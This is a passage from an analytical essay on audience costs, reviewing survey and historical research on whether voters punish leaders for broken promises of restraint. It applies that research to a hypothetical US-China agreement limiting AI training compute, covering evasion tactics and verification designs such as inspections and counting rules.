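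Survey respondents also read about one event, with little else competing for their attention, and give their opinion within minutes. Real voters may never hear about a breach, or may hear about it years before they vote. By the time they vote, the president will have offered a justification, and party loyalty will have affected how they receive it. This difference is especially large for a promise to halt AI training, because a breach could stay hidden in a data center. Because every respondent learns of the breach, the experiment does not estimate *q* in the earlier formula, the chance that voters find out and punish it. It gives only a rough idea of *c*, the political loss if they do.

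Approval ratings could also understate the danger to a leader. Tomz found that the penalty was especially strong among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. Lost approval can weaken a president in Congress long before an election.

### Estimates from real disputes

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, instead infer the penalty from what governments do. In their model, two countries choose every month between peace, a threatening move and an attack. If they are already in a dispute, a country that steps down while the other stands firm or escalates incurs an audience cost. Each country has its own cost, which stays the same over time. The model also allows for other influences on the decision to fight, such as military strength and trade.

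The study fitted this model to data on 179 pairs of countries between 1993 and 2007 to find the costs that best explained their behavior. This addresses Schultz's problem because the model accounts for leaders who avoid a penalty they expect, so a country's record is informative even if it never backed down. Every estimate was a penalty rather than a reward. Democracies had larger costs than other regimes on average, but there were many exceptions.

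Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then asked how behavior in the model would change if one country's audience cost rose. They counted each pair twice, once from each country's side:

- In 78 percent of cases, the country with the higher cost backed down less often.
- In 75 percent, its opponent backed down more often.
- In 81 percent, the country became more likely to start a dispute.
- In 84 percent, its opponent became less likely to start one.

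The finding about starting disputes contradicts several earlier studies, which concluded that leaders with more to lose at home are more cautious. In the model, a higher audience cost makes it harder for a leader to back down, so the opponent is more likely to give in and starting a dispute becomes more attractive. Opponents can see this too and start fewer disputes of their own, which usually outweighs the leader's greater willingness to start them. Raising one country's audience cost made lasting peace more likely in 65 percent of cases, and raising both countries' costs did so in 80 percent of pairs.

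Lebanon and Israel are an exception. A higher audience cost for Lebanon made both countries less likely to start a dispute, but the disputes that broke out lasted three to four months longer, so there was less peace overall.

The result most relevant to a promise of AI restraint is probably that democracies facing a rival state had smaller audience costs. Their costs were roughly similar to those of autocracies with legal procedures for removing a leader, a group that includes China. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give their leaders more leeway when dealing with a rival, which in their data means leeway to back down from a confrontation. If voters were equally forgiving of a president who broke a promise to a rival, American promises would be weakest with China, where they are most needed.

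That is an inference from a different kind of commitment. The estimates also include anything that makes backing down painful for a country, so punishment by voters may be only part of what they measure. The paper also warns that its numbers cannot be compared with the approval ratings from experiments. Finally, the data record threats and attacks but not promises of restraint, so a government keeping a promise not to act would appear only as a country at peace.

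## Experiments on leaders who break promises of restraint

If voters dislike a mismatch between a leader's words and actions, they should punish leaders both for abandoning threats and for breaking promises not to act. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this prediction in *Backing Out or Backing In* (2015). They call it backing out when a leader threatens to act and then does not, and backing in when a leader promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. One of their examples of backing in is Abraham Lincoln, who said in his 1861 inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter in April, and by the end of June Lincoln was arranging an attack on Southern troops in Virginia.

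### A promise to stay out of a war

In the summer of 2014, Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read a story much like Tomz's, in which one country invades another. The US president either said the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president then either sent troops or kept them at home.

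Two further groups read about a president who changed course after receiving new information. Whether the president had first promised to stay out or threatened to intervene, the information suggested that the reversal was in the national interest, and military experts agreed. Each of the six groups had about 370 members, and the story ended before the outcome of the president's decision was known. The table shows how many respondents approved of the way the president handled the situation.

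| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops after new information | 51% |
| Will send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Will send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Will send troops | Stayed out after new information | 65% |

A president who backed out of the threat did 22 points worse than one who stayed out all along. To measure the penalty for backing in, Levy and colleagues compared two presidents who both sent troops, one after threatening to do so and the other after promising not to. The president who broke the promise did 12 points worse. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 19 points, so the penalty is unlikely to be zero but could be small. It is also smaller than the penalty for backing out, and chance does not readily explain the difference.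 The respondents were younger, more educated and more often male than Americans in general, but the pattern was similar among both men and women, and among people with more and less education.

Comparing two presidents who took the same action helps separate the reaction to the broken promise from the reaction to the war. The separation is imperfect because the president who made a threat also gave the invader a warning and a chance to stop, and respondents may have given credit for that. A president who said nothing and then intervened would have made a cleaner comparison. Levy and colleagues did not include one, though they note that people might respond differently to silence than to a promise.

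A president who has already made the promise can keep it for 51 percent approval or break it for 41 percent. That 10-point loss is close to the 12-point penalty only because Americans liked the two policies about equally. Approval was 53 percent for the president who threatened and fought, and 51 percent for the one who promised to stay out and did. Voters might not be so evenly split over a training run that put the United States far ahead of China. If approval for the training run were more than 12 points higher than for restraint, a president would gain approval by breaking the promise, even after a 12-point penalty.

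### New information and the meaning of "stay out"

New information raised the president's approval far more after a threat than after a promise. A president who threatened to fight but backed out because of new information won 65 percent approval, 36 points more than one who backed out without explanation and 14 points more than one who stayed out from the start. Respondents seem to have admired a leader who was ready to fight but reconsidered. Levy and colleagues borrowed this part of the design from an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, who found a similar pattern.

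When a president broke a promise to stay out, new information raised approval by only 10 points, from 41 to 51 percent, but that was enough to remove the penalty. Approval was as high as for a president who kept the promise, and almost as high as for one who threatened to fight and then fought. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the agreement of military experts separately. Each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more.

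One reason for the difference may be that some respondents had already thought of an excuse for the president. Levy and colleagues asked people who had read about an unexplained reversal whether they thought the president had received new information. Those who had read about backing in were 8 percentage points more likely to think so than those who had read about backing out. For many of them, an official explanation would only repeat what they already assumed. The result doesn't show why they assumed it, but perhaps people find it harder to believe that a president would go to war on a whim than that one would lose their nerve.

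The wording of the commitments may also matter. In the threat, the president said American troops would help push out the invader if the attack continued, so a failure to follow through was easy to see. The promise to stay out had no conditions or time limit. Levy and colleagues think respondents probably understood it as a promise to stay out "at this time", in which case a president who later intervened had not clearly broken it. They suggest comparing "we will not intervene" with versions that include "at this time" or "under no circumstances", but they left that test to later research.

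A promise to halt all training runs above a stated amount of computing power is more definite than a promise to stay out of a war. Voters could not easily mistake it for a passing intention, so there is reason to expect a penalty larger than 12 points. But the promise would probably include terms for ending it. Finke's treaty lets a signatory leave with four months' notice, and the president in the earlier example promised to hold back only as long as China did. If the president then ordered a large training run, some voters might assume that China had cheated first, just as Levy's respondents assumed that the president had learned something new.

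The advisers' report that a single training run would put the United States far ahead also closely resembles the new information in the experiment. It would come from experts and show that breaking the promise served the national interest. The results from those two groups suggest that a president who could point to such a report might lose no support. However, the story presented the new information as fact. A real president would have to persuade voters that the report existed and was right, while political opponents disputed both.

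### Which harm voters saw in the broken promise

Levy and colleagues also asked respondents whether the president was competent, whether the episode had hurt the country's reputation, and whether other countries would believe future American threats and promises. After an abandoned threat, the share giving the unfavorable answer rose by more than 30 points on each question. After a broken promise to stay out, the share calling the president incompetent rose by only 8 points, and views of the country's reputation changed little. But the share who thought other countries would stop believing the United States still rose by more than 30 points.

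Smith's theory about competence therefore explains little of the penalty for backing in. Guisinger and Smith's theory about honesty fits better, because respondents did recognize the damage to American credibility. But approval fell only about half as much as it did after an abandoned threat, so some respondents apparently saw the damage and did not hold it against the president.

The answers about reputation are harder to interpret. Levy and colleagues suspect that many people take a country's reputation to mean its reputation for toughness, which sending troops does not harm. A later round of the survey asked whether the president had acted morally. Respondents judged both kinds of reversal less moral than consistent behavior, but the effect was weaker for backing in.

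If Americans reacted to a broken AI promise in the same way, most would understand that China had less reason to trust the United States afterwards, but whether they punished the president would depend on how much they valued that trust. The promise in Levy's story was also one-sided, and was made to the American public at least as much as to any foreign government. A president who broke a mutual halt on AI training would be cheating a country that had given something up in return. Some voters would probably find that worse, while others might think a rival deserved it.

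### Repeating the experiment

Later experiments have not settled whether voters punish backing in. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, describes the evidence on broken commitments to peace as mixed. On one side, Takei reports that Quek (2017) used a design similar to Levy's and also found that people punish a leader for breaking such a commitment.

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (Takei and Paolino, 2022) reports a direct repeat of Levy's experiment, run in July and August 2021, with a different result. Respondents punished a president who backed out of a threat, as respondents have in many other studies. But they supported a president who backed into a conflict as much as one who had behaved consistently. Takei and Paolino conclude that scholars may have overstated the importance of consistency, or that people punish this kind of inconsistency only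 at certain times and in certain contexts.

Chance could account for part of the disagreement. The lower end of the original estimate was only 4 points, and a second survey could easily miss a penalty that small. Public opinion may also have changed in the seven years between the surveys. Greater support for war would not by itself explain the result, though, because Levy and colleagues measured the penalty by comparing two presidents who both sent troops. People would have to have become more tolerant of the reversal itself, perhaps because they were more willing to assume the president had a good reason.

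A survey in an allied country gives some idea of what else people weigh when a leader decides whether to join a war. In *Public Opinions in the Philippines about a Taiwan Crisis*, Bernardo and Cao (2026) describe written answers from 1,200 Filipinos surveyed in September 2025. Respondents read a scenario in which China had invaded Taiwan and the United States had called on others to join forces with it. They then said whether they approved of the Philippine president's decision to join or stay out, and why. These answers alone cannot show whether Filipinos would punish a broken commitment, and Bernardo and Cao were still analyzing the survey's experimental part when they published them.

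Respondents who approved of joining most often mentioned their country's alliance with the United States. Some thought the alliance obliged the Philippines to fight, and others thought the Philippines should help a partner whose help it might need. Some also mentioned solidarity with Taiwan as another target of Chinese pressure, or the Filipinos who work there. Opponents mentioned the danger to the region, the damage to the economy and China's much greater strength. All of these reasons apply to the decision regardless of what the president had said beforehand.

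Reasons like these can move opinion in opposite directions, so the average penalty can be zero, as Takei and Paolino found for backing in, even if many people reacted. If half the public became 10 points more favorable to the leader because they thought the broken promise had made the country safer, and the other half became 10 points less favorable because they thought it had made the country less safe, the average would not change. A broken AI promise could divide Americans in the same way. Those who thought the training run protected the country from China would forgive the president, while those who thought it made a catastrophe more likely would not.

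In one respect, the Taiwan scenario is closer to an AI race than Levy's story is. Levy's respondents read about two unnamed countries, and the president had no obvious national goal in intervening. The Filipino respondents were considering a named rival and an alliance their country depends on. An American president who broke an AI promise could likewise tell voters which country the United States was trying to outpace by doing so.

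Any halt on AI training would also require China to keep its side, and there is less evidence about how Chinese citizens react to a broken promise of restraint. Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, have designed an experiment to test this, in which Chinese respondents each read one of eight versions of a territorial dispute. They expect respondents to disapprove of leaders who escalate after pledging restraint, which they call a Type II audience cost. They also test whether the government can reduce this disapproval by blaming "foreign entanglement" or a "betrayal of trust", themes taken from Chinese diplomatic language. A government that had broken an AI agreement could easily use either.

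### Trade agreements and settled opinions

Trade agreements allow a test of broken promises without the immediate risk to lives that comes with a decision to send troops. Governments that sign them promise, among other things, not to put up certain barriers against foreign goods. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies*, used such agreements to ask whether people care more about a leader's consistency or about the policy itself.

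Chaudoin ran a randomized survey experiment that took account of respondents' views on trade. People who had expressed a preference for or against free trade reacted little to learning that their leader had broken an agreement. This makes sense, because people who want protection from imports already like a new trade barrier and still like it when it breaks an agreement. Supporters of free trade already dislike the barrier, so the broken agreement gives them little extra reason to disapprove. People without a firm view have less to go on, so the broken promise can matter more to them.

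The size of the penalty would then depend on how many people had a firm view on trade. In a hypothetical case, a leader who breaks an agreement loses the approval of 2% of people with a firm view and 15% of those without one. The leader's overall approval would fall by 4.6 points if four fifths of the public had a firm view, and by 9.8 points if only two fifths did.

For AI, this suggests that a promise might bind a president most while the public was undecided about a race with China. As more people came to favor or fear the race, fewer would judge a training run by whether the president had promised not to order it. The promise would therefore bind the president less if AI became a central political issue, even though more voters would be paying attention.

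An AI agreement would resemble a trade agreement in that both are international commitments with large economic consequences, and particular industries would gain if the government broke its word. But a country harmed by a broken trade agreement can complain to the World Trade Organization or impose tariffs of its own. If breaking an AI agreement gave one side a decisive strategic advantage, the other side might have no effective way to respond. An American voter who foresaw this would have less reason to fear retaliation.

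In *US allies' foreign policy alignment in an era of great power competition*, Lee, Yang and Son studied a different commitment outside war. In 2021 they asked South Koreans about a government that went back on a public commitment about joining the Quad, a security partnership between the United States, Japan, India and Australia. They found that the leadership would face substantial audience costs. The commitment resembles a promise of AI restraint in that South Korea had to consider how both Washington and Beijing would react. But joining a partnership is a public act, so the government could not have kept its change of course secret.

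### Climate pledges

A climate pledge is probably the existing commitment most similar in form to a ceiling on AI training. A government publicly accepts a numerical limit on something it would profit from doing more of, and it faces no formal penalty for exceeding that limit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for reducing greenhouse gas emissions. In *Do Pledges Bind*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) ran three experiments with American adults to test whether voters punish politicians who abandon such a target.

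In one of these experiments, 2,013 people read that the United States had pledged in 2025 to cut its emissions to 65 percent below their 2005 level by 2035. They then chose between two imaginary candidates for president in 2028, and repeated the exercise ten times with new pairs. The candidates differed at random in twelve ways, including their party, age, and positions on taxes and health care. Some candidates promised to meet the pledge in order to avert the worst effects of climate change. Others said they would not meet it, in order to keep fossil fuel energy cheap.

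Candidates who supported the pledge won 53 percent of the time, and those who rejected it won 47 percent. This difference was larger than the effect of a candidate's position on health care or immigration, although a promise to cut taxes only for the rich made a candidate 16 points less likely to win. The 6-point difference may be an underestimate, because some people answer long surveys carelessly. When Casler and colleagues assumed that a quarter of respondents had done so and corrected for it, the difference grew to about 13 points.

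These numbers are about votes, which makes them more useful than approval ratings. The penalty for rejecting the pledge depended on the voter's party. Rejecting it lowered a candidate's support among Democrats by 13 points before any correction, while Republicans very slightly favored candidates who rejected it. Party loyalty limited the effect even among Democrats. In contests between the two parties, they chose the Democratic candidate 67 percent of the time overall and 60 percent of the time when that candidate rejected the pledge. Their views on the pledge mattered much more in primaries, where party loyalty could not decide the choice.

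Respondents held the 2028 candidates to the 2025 pledge even though the candidates had not necessarily made it themselves. This is encouraging for a promise of AI restraint, which would have to bind later presidents as well as the one who made it. But the candidates announced their intentions before the election, and a president who secretly ordered a training run would not give voters the same chance to respond.

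Part of the 6-point loss was surely a reaction to the climate policy itself rather than to the pledge. Casler and colleagues designed another experiment to isolate the pledge's effect. All respondents read about a president with generally pro-climate policies, and those who also read that the policies would probably help the United States meet its climate goals approved of the president more. Casler and colleagues conclude that people value keeping the commitment in addition to liking green policies. That may be right, but the extra sentence also makes the policies sound more effective, so some respondents may have been responding to the expected results rather than to the kept commitment.

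Another version of the experiment tested whether it matters what other countries do. It varied whether a president was on course to meet the American pledge and whether comparable countries were on course to meet theirs. Democrats, Republicans and independents all disapproved of failing to meet the pledge, and people disapproved more when the other countries were keeping theirs. Respondents also thought that failure would damage the country's reputation abroad. Republicans objected to a missed target when a survey asked about it on its own, but did not vote against candidates who planned to miss it. Voters might likewise tell a pollster that a president was wrong to break a promise about AI and then vote for that president anyway.

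The finding about other countries suggests that visible Chinese compliance would make an American breach more politically damaging for the president. If inspectors regularly reported that China was respecting the ceiling, the president would find it harder to claim that the United States was only responding in kind. If nobody could tell what China was doing, voters might be more forgiving.

A numerical target may also make a breach easier to explain to the public. Casler and colleagues studied about 95,000 short television news clips about climate change. Clips that mentioned Paris were about 10 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "target", "pledge" or "fail". They argue that the Paris Agreement encouraged journalists to describe countries as either on or off track. Journalists could cover a ceiling on computing power in the same way. But outside organizations can estimate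 a country's emissions and publish the results every year, while a training run takes place inside a data center that journalists cannot inspect.

Foreign criticism can add to the pressure at home. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz used national samples of Americans to study how the public responds when other countries shame the United States over the Paris Agreement. The criticism increased public support for complying, by an amount that depended on what the United States had done. Other governments would probably also condemn the United States for breaking an AI agreement. But the loudest complaints would come from China, and an American president could present them as proof that the training run had worked.

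Climate pledges differ from AI promises most in what a country gains by breaking them. A government that misses its emissions target may have cheaper energy for a while, but it does not gain power over the countries that met theirs. It can also return to the target later. If a president broke an AI promise in order to gain a lasting lead, promising to comply again would not undo the effect on China.

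### How much weight the evidence can bear

The research supports the claim that some voters, in some circumstances, will hold a broken promise of restraint against their leader, but it gives much less support to any particular estimate of how many. Levy and colleagues' figure of 12 points comes from the experiment that most resembles a broken AI promise. Giving equal weight to Takei and Paolino's replication would roughly halve that estimate, and it could fall to zero if the president also had an explanation that voters believed. The climate experiments suggest that breaking a promise can lose a leader votes, but mainly among voters who already wanted the promised policy.

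The evidence is stronger that the public punishes a leader less for breaking a promise of restraint than for abandoning a threat. Levy and colleagues found a difference of 10 points between the two penalties, and Takei and Paolino found a penalty only for abandoning the threat. A Chinese official who relied on the much larger literature on threats would therefore probably overestimate how strongly public opinion would hold an American president to a promise to halt AI training.

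The wording and terms of a promise might narrow that gap. The design most likely to do so would state a limit that voters could not take to mean "for now", leave few grounds for withdrawal, and include inspections that showed the public whether China was complying. Each feature would make it harder for voters to assume that the president had a good excuse. This is an inference from experiments on other subjects, and in none of them could the leader gain a lasting advantage over the country that had relied on the promise.

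## How leaders avoid punishment for a broken promise

A president who breaks a promise can try to soften voters' reaction, which lowers *c*, the political loss in the earlier formula, or keep voters from noticing, which lowers *q*, the chance that they find out and punish the breach. Beijing can foresee both moves when it hears the promise, so their availability weakens the promise even if the president never uses them.

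### Citing new information

The simplest excuse is that the facts have changed. Voters usually can't tell whether a leader made a commitment in bad faith or learned something afterwards, and a good reason for changing course can make the leader look careful instead of dishonest. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz 2012) found that voters punished a president less for abandoning a threat if the president cited new information. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, new information also softened the reaction to a broken promise to stay out of a war, though less than it did for an abandoned threat.

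A leader may sometimes avoid punishment without citing new facts. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) reports an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition. Respondents read about a threat that Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president had made and then abandoned. Trump and Obama both lost less support if they said that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this justification from Trump, although they doubted his credibility.

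Trager and Vavreck tested a similar explanation, and it did not reduce the penalty. The president in their scenario said that using force was not in the country's interest "at this time" and that the United States would use diplomatic leverage to make the invader withdraw. It is unclear why the results differ. Perhaps people more readily accept an excuse from a president they can picture, or perhaps "at this time" sounded evasive. A president would probably be safer citing a new fact than appealing to the national interest in general.

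A president who wanted to break a promise about AI could usually cite new facts to justify it. AI developers release new models every few months, so many of the estimates behind a promise meant to last for years would go out of date while it was still in force. If the president had justified a halt in training by saying that nobody could control larger systems, the president could cite a favorable safety test as the reason for ending it. If the justification was that China was holding back too, the president could cite a surprisingly good Chinese model. Because either reason might be genuine, it would be a useful excuse for a president who would have ordered the training run anyway.

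### Choosing vague words

A leader can also make punishment easier to avoid by wording the promise loosely. Trager and Vavreck compare two American presidents. In 1990 George H. W. Bush said that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand", without saying what he would do. In 1962 John F. Kennedy said on television that ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba would be turned back. Trager and Vavreck expect that Kennedy would have faced more punishment for doing nothing, because everyone could see what he had promised.

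Their first experiment tested this idea on 10,400 Americans in 2006. Respondents read that a foreign government had massed troops on a smaller neighbor's border. The president then made one of three statements, the invasion went ahead, and the United States did not use force. The table shows what respondents thought of the president's handling of the crisis.

| What the president said | Approved | Neither | Disapproved |
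|---|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| The United States would "not tolerate" the invasion | 25% | 29% | 46% |
| The US military would protect the smaller country | 16% | 23% | 61% |

Backing down from the specific threat lowered the president's approval by 24 points, and backing down from the vague one lowered it by about 15. The vague wording therefore reduced the penalty by more than a third, but most of it remained. Voters apparently understood that even the vague statement committed the president to something.

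Trager and Vavreck also showed that a specific threat can commit a leader to fight, because even an unsuccessful war can hurt approval less than backing down. In their second experiment, with 2,500 respondents in 2008, 24 percent approved of a president who promised military protection and then backed down. Approval was 40 percent for a president who kept the promise but lost 4,000 American troops and failed to drive out the invader, and 55 percent for one who won with the same losses.

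That result applies poorly to a promise of restraint. Only 35 percent of respondents in the second experiment approved of a president who stayed out from the beginning, so they did not clearly prefer inaction even to a lost war. A president who keeps a promise to hold back gives such voters consistency, but not the action they would also get from a president who carries out a threat.

Whether a promise is specific or vague should still matter for AI. A president who promises that "America will not race recklessly toward superintelligence" can later call almost any training run responsible. Promising that "No American developer will use more than this amount of computing power to train a model" would remove that freedom. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for the second promise, and they would learn something about the president's plans if the United States refused to state a number.

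### Doing something else instead

Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) examines leaders who replace the action they threatened with a milder one. A president who has threatened military force might impose sanctions instead. Lin-Greenberg calls this backing up and presents it as a way to reduce the penalty for an abandoned threat. The milder action gives voters some evidence that the leader meant to oppose the other country. In the excuse that failed in Trager and Vavreck's study, by contrast, the president only announced a plan to use diplomacy.

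A president who broke a promise of restraint could offer a milder form of restraint, such as a promise not to use a model in place of a promise not to build it. Suppose the president orders a training run at three times the agreed limit but announces that the model will stay inside a guarded laboratory, that outside experts will test it, and that the armed forces will not use it for a year. Voters who supported the halt because they feared accidents might be largely satisfied.

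Safety tests in an American laboratory could reassure American voters while doing nothing for China's security. Beijing would have much less reason to be satisfied, because the United States would have the model and could use it later. Sanctions at least hurt the country the leader had threatened, so both voters and the foreign government can see that the leader did something. Substitution may therefore work better for a broken AI promise than for an abandoned threat, since the substitute only has to satisfy the people who can punish the president.

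### Relying on party loyalty

The experiments on threats mostly suggest that members of a president's own party also punish the president for backing down. Evers and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down, and that the public applied the same standard to Trump, Obama and an unnamed president. Trager and Vavreck found no party differences in the basic penalty either. In their experiment, whether the opposition party in Congress supported or criticized the president had no measurable effect on how much the wording of the threat mattered.

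Some evidence suggests that loyalty helps leaders more when they abandon a position against acting. In April 2017 Trump ordered air strikes on Syria after years of publicly opposing them. Evers and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* article from the following month, in which Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald reported that his supporters did not care about the reversal. The case is only partly comparable to a broken promise, because Trump had mostly given opinions about what Obama should do rather than promises about his own conduct.

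Loyal voters can also keep voting for a leader even when the leader's approval rating falls. In the climate experiment by Casler and colleagues, Democrats usually supported their party's candidate even when that candidate rejected the Paris pledge.

A party's reputation can also help a leader. Trager and Vavreck reasoned that voters know little about whether a war is necessary, so they look at who chose it. If a president from the more dovish party goes to war, voters infer that there was probably no alternative. Among independents, 63 percent disapproved of a Republican president who fought and lost a war, compared with 37 percent for a Democrat. When the president stayed out, 65 percent disapproved of the Democrat and 23 percent of the Republican. Fewer than 50 independents judged each outcome, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between the Republican and Democratic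 patterns is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same inference could protect a president with a reputation for caution about AI. Suppose voters think there is a 30 percent chance that a training run above the limit is necessary. A cautious president would order the run only if it was necessary, while an eager one would also order it half the time when it wasn't. If the president orders the run, voters should be certain it was necessary if the president is cautious, but should put the chance at only 46 percent if the president is eager. Voters may therefore be most willing to forgive a broken promise when the president who made it seemed most sincere.

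Support from the other party might also help. Trager and Vavreck found that Democratic support in Congress raised approval of a Republican president who went to war from 40 to 51 percent. Their sample was too small to establish this effect, but they did show that each party's support helped most when it went against the party's reputation. If the parties agreed about the danger from China, a president could seek the opposition's approval before breaking the promise and leave angry voters with no major party to turn to.

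### Getting help from the rival

Kai Quek's 2021 work on "untying hands" considers how an opponent can make it easier for a leader to back down from a threat. If the opponent makes a conciliatory move, the leader can present a retreat as a reasonable response. The opponent has a good reason to help, because it wants the leader to abandon the threat.

When a leader promises restraint, the rival wants the leader to keep that promise. Beijing would not knowingly make it easier for an American president to resume large training runs, unless it wanted to resume its own. In that case the two governments could agree to raise the limit, and neither would break its word.

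Beijing could still unintentionally give the president a justification for breaking the promise. A military exercise near Taiwan, a cyberattack or a boastful speech about Chinese AI would let the president argue that circumstances had changed. Evidence that China had itself broken the agreement would help the president most.

### Why "they cheated first" is such a good excuse

The president in the running example promised to hold back only as long as China did. If China has secretly exceeded the limit, an American training run breaks no promise, and voters have nothing to punish. The president can therefore claim to have kept the promise instead of asking voters to forgive a breach, as other excuses require. This excuse also suits voters who care about honesty, since it presents China as the dishonest party.

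When nobody can check China's compliance, the accusation that it cheated is persuasive even if voters don't much trust the president. Suppose voters think there is a 40 percent chance that China is cheating, and that their president is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic. An honest president would accuse China only if it had cheated, while an opportunistic one would accuse it regardless. If the president then accuses China, voters should raise their estimate to 57 percent, which means they think China has probably cheated even though they know the president may be lying.

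Inspections change this calculation. Suppose inspectors would catch Chinese cheating nine times out of ten, would never raise a false alarm, and have found nothing. Before any accusation, voters should think there is about a 6 percent chance that China is cheating. The president's accusation would raise that estimate to only about 12 percent.

Without inspections, China would have no good way to defend itself against the accusation. It could open the data centers that American officials already knew about, but it could not prove that there were no others. The president could refuse to publish any evidence by saying that it would expose a spy. A president who had evidence might reasonably say the same thing, so voters could not tell whether any existed.

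China's government could make the same accusation against the United States, and its control of the domestic press would make it harder for Chinese citizens to question the accusation. Each government therefore has a self-interested reason to accept inspectors. By letting them into its data centers, China would take away the American president's best excuse for breaking a promise of AI restraint.

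### Secrecy, technical ambiguity and private companies

Leaders have always had excuses, but AI also offers unusual ways to keep voters from recognizing a breach at all.

The first way is secrecy, which may not have to last long. Trager and Vavreck open their article with a 1971 conversation in which Henry Kissinger advised Richard Nixon to delay ending the Vietnam War so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election. A president could likewise time a training run that breaks the promise so that the news comes out after the vote. By then, the run might also have produced benefits the president could point to.

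Secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them. Suppose 200 engineers and officials know that a run has exceeded the limit, and each has a half-percent chance of telling a journalist before the election. The chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. If the president restricted the knowledge to 40 people, the chance would fall to about 18 percent. These numbers assume that people decide independently, but their colleagues' actions might embolden or frighten them.

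Someone must also be free to publish the leak. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that a free press is an important influence on how large a country's audience costs are. A government that controls its newspapers can hide a broken promise more easily, but a foreign government that knows this has less reason to believe the promise. Judged by press freedom alone, an American pledge should be more credible to Beijing than a Chinese pledge is to Washington.

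Technical ambiguity can protect a president even when the facts are public. Suppose the limit is 100 units of computing power per training run. A company uses 90 units to train a model, then 60 more to improve its reasoning, and counts the second stage as a separate run. It has used 150 units on one model, but the president can say no run exceeded 100. Similar disputes could arise over a model that learns from the output of a larger one, or over the computing power a finished model uses while answering questions.

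*Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding* (2016) describes an experiment in which 1,602 Americans read about a US operation to capture Islamic State militants hiding in a civilian area of Iraq. The story, presented in August 2015, involved chemical incapacitants, whose legal status is ambiguous and technical. Respondents were therefore not expected to recognize these agents as clearly illegal, as they might a well-known chemical weapon. Because of this, the experiment could separate a broken policy commitment from a broken law by telling some respondents about the commitment but nothing about legality.

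Voters would be in much the same position after the 150-unit training. Few could decide for themselves whether the second stage counted, so their reaction would depend on whom they believed. If one expert on television called it a clear violation and another called it routine engineering, many voters would probably follow their party or lose interest.

Finally, the president could blame a company. Suppose an American developer exceeds the promised limit with quiet encouragement from officials. When the news comes out, the president expresses anger and fines the company an amount it can easily afford. The model remains in the United States, and the government later buys access to it. To punish the president for dishonesty, voters would need evidence that the president knew. Without that evidence, they could only accuse the president of weak supervision, a less serious charge.

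A president could avoid much of the punishment at home by blaming a company for the breach. Beijing would care less about who gave the order, because as long as the United States kept the model, China would face the same danger whether the president had planned the breach or merely profited from it.

### Pledges that make a breach easier to see

These ways of avoiding punishment compound. Levy and colleagues found a 12-point penalty. If an excuse halved that penalty and the chance of discovery before the election were 63 percent, the president's expected loss would be less than 4 points. A foreign government deciding how much to trust the promise would have to use the smaller number.

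Negotiators can close some of these escape routes in advance. Trager and Vavreck's results favor a definite commitment, which for AI would mean a numerical limit and rules for what counts toward it. A rule that counted all the computing power used on a model, at every stage, would make the 150-unit case a clear violation, which journalists could report without having to judge a dispute between engineers. The rules would need regular revision as training methods changed, and each revision could reopen a loophole.

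The pledge could also make the president answerable for what companies do. Developers might need a license before any large training run, so that an official would have either approved the run or failed to stop an illegal one. The president could also promise in advance to make an offending company delete its model. Voters could then judge whether the president's anger at the company was real by checking whether the model had been deleted.

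A withdrawal clause, such as the four months' notice in Finke's treaty, can also make a secret violation harder to justify. A president with a good reason to resume training could give notice, explain the reason and face questions about it. A president who instead ordered a secret run would have to explain why legal withdrawal was not good enough. The best answer would be that four months was too long to wait, which would be most convincing when a decisive advantage was at stake.

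If voters trust the inspectors, they can rely on them to check the president's claim that China cheated first. An international team with access to both countries' data centers would be more convincing than either government's intelligence service. The president could still allege that China was hiding a site inspectors had never visited. An agreement could require a government to request an inspection of the suspected site before responding to the alleged violation.

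An opposition party with its own access to information could check evidence that the public cannot see. Senior members of both parties in Congress already receive classified briefings. If the agreement entitled them to see any evidence of Chinese cheating, the president could not easily invent it, and real evidence could win their support without exposing a spy. Trager and Vavreck found no overall effect of opposition support or criticism, but their respondents already knew what the president had said and done. An opposition that revealed a hidden training run would be telling voters about a violation they could not punish without knowing about it.

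The opposition might also keep quiet about a breach. Its leaders could agree that the United States needed the lead in AI, or fear that voters would blame them for helping China. The opposition's access to information would protect the promise only if exposing the breach could win votes.

An American president who planned to keep the promise would lose little by accepting inspections, counting rules and briefings for the opposition. One who planned to break it would resist them, or accept them in principle and keep arguing over the details. Some sincere presidents would also resist, because inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Still, Beijing would learn more from a president's willingness to accept these terms than from the promise alone.

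## What historical cases show

In experiments, many people disapprove of a broken commitment that is described to them. Historians can ask whether such disapproval ever changed what a government did, because they can read what leaders said to each other in private. In 2011 and 2012, scholars studying threats searched the records of major international crises for signs of audience costs and found very few. There is less historical evidence about broken promises not to act, and the best-documented case is the pause in nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961.

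### A dozen great-power crises

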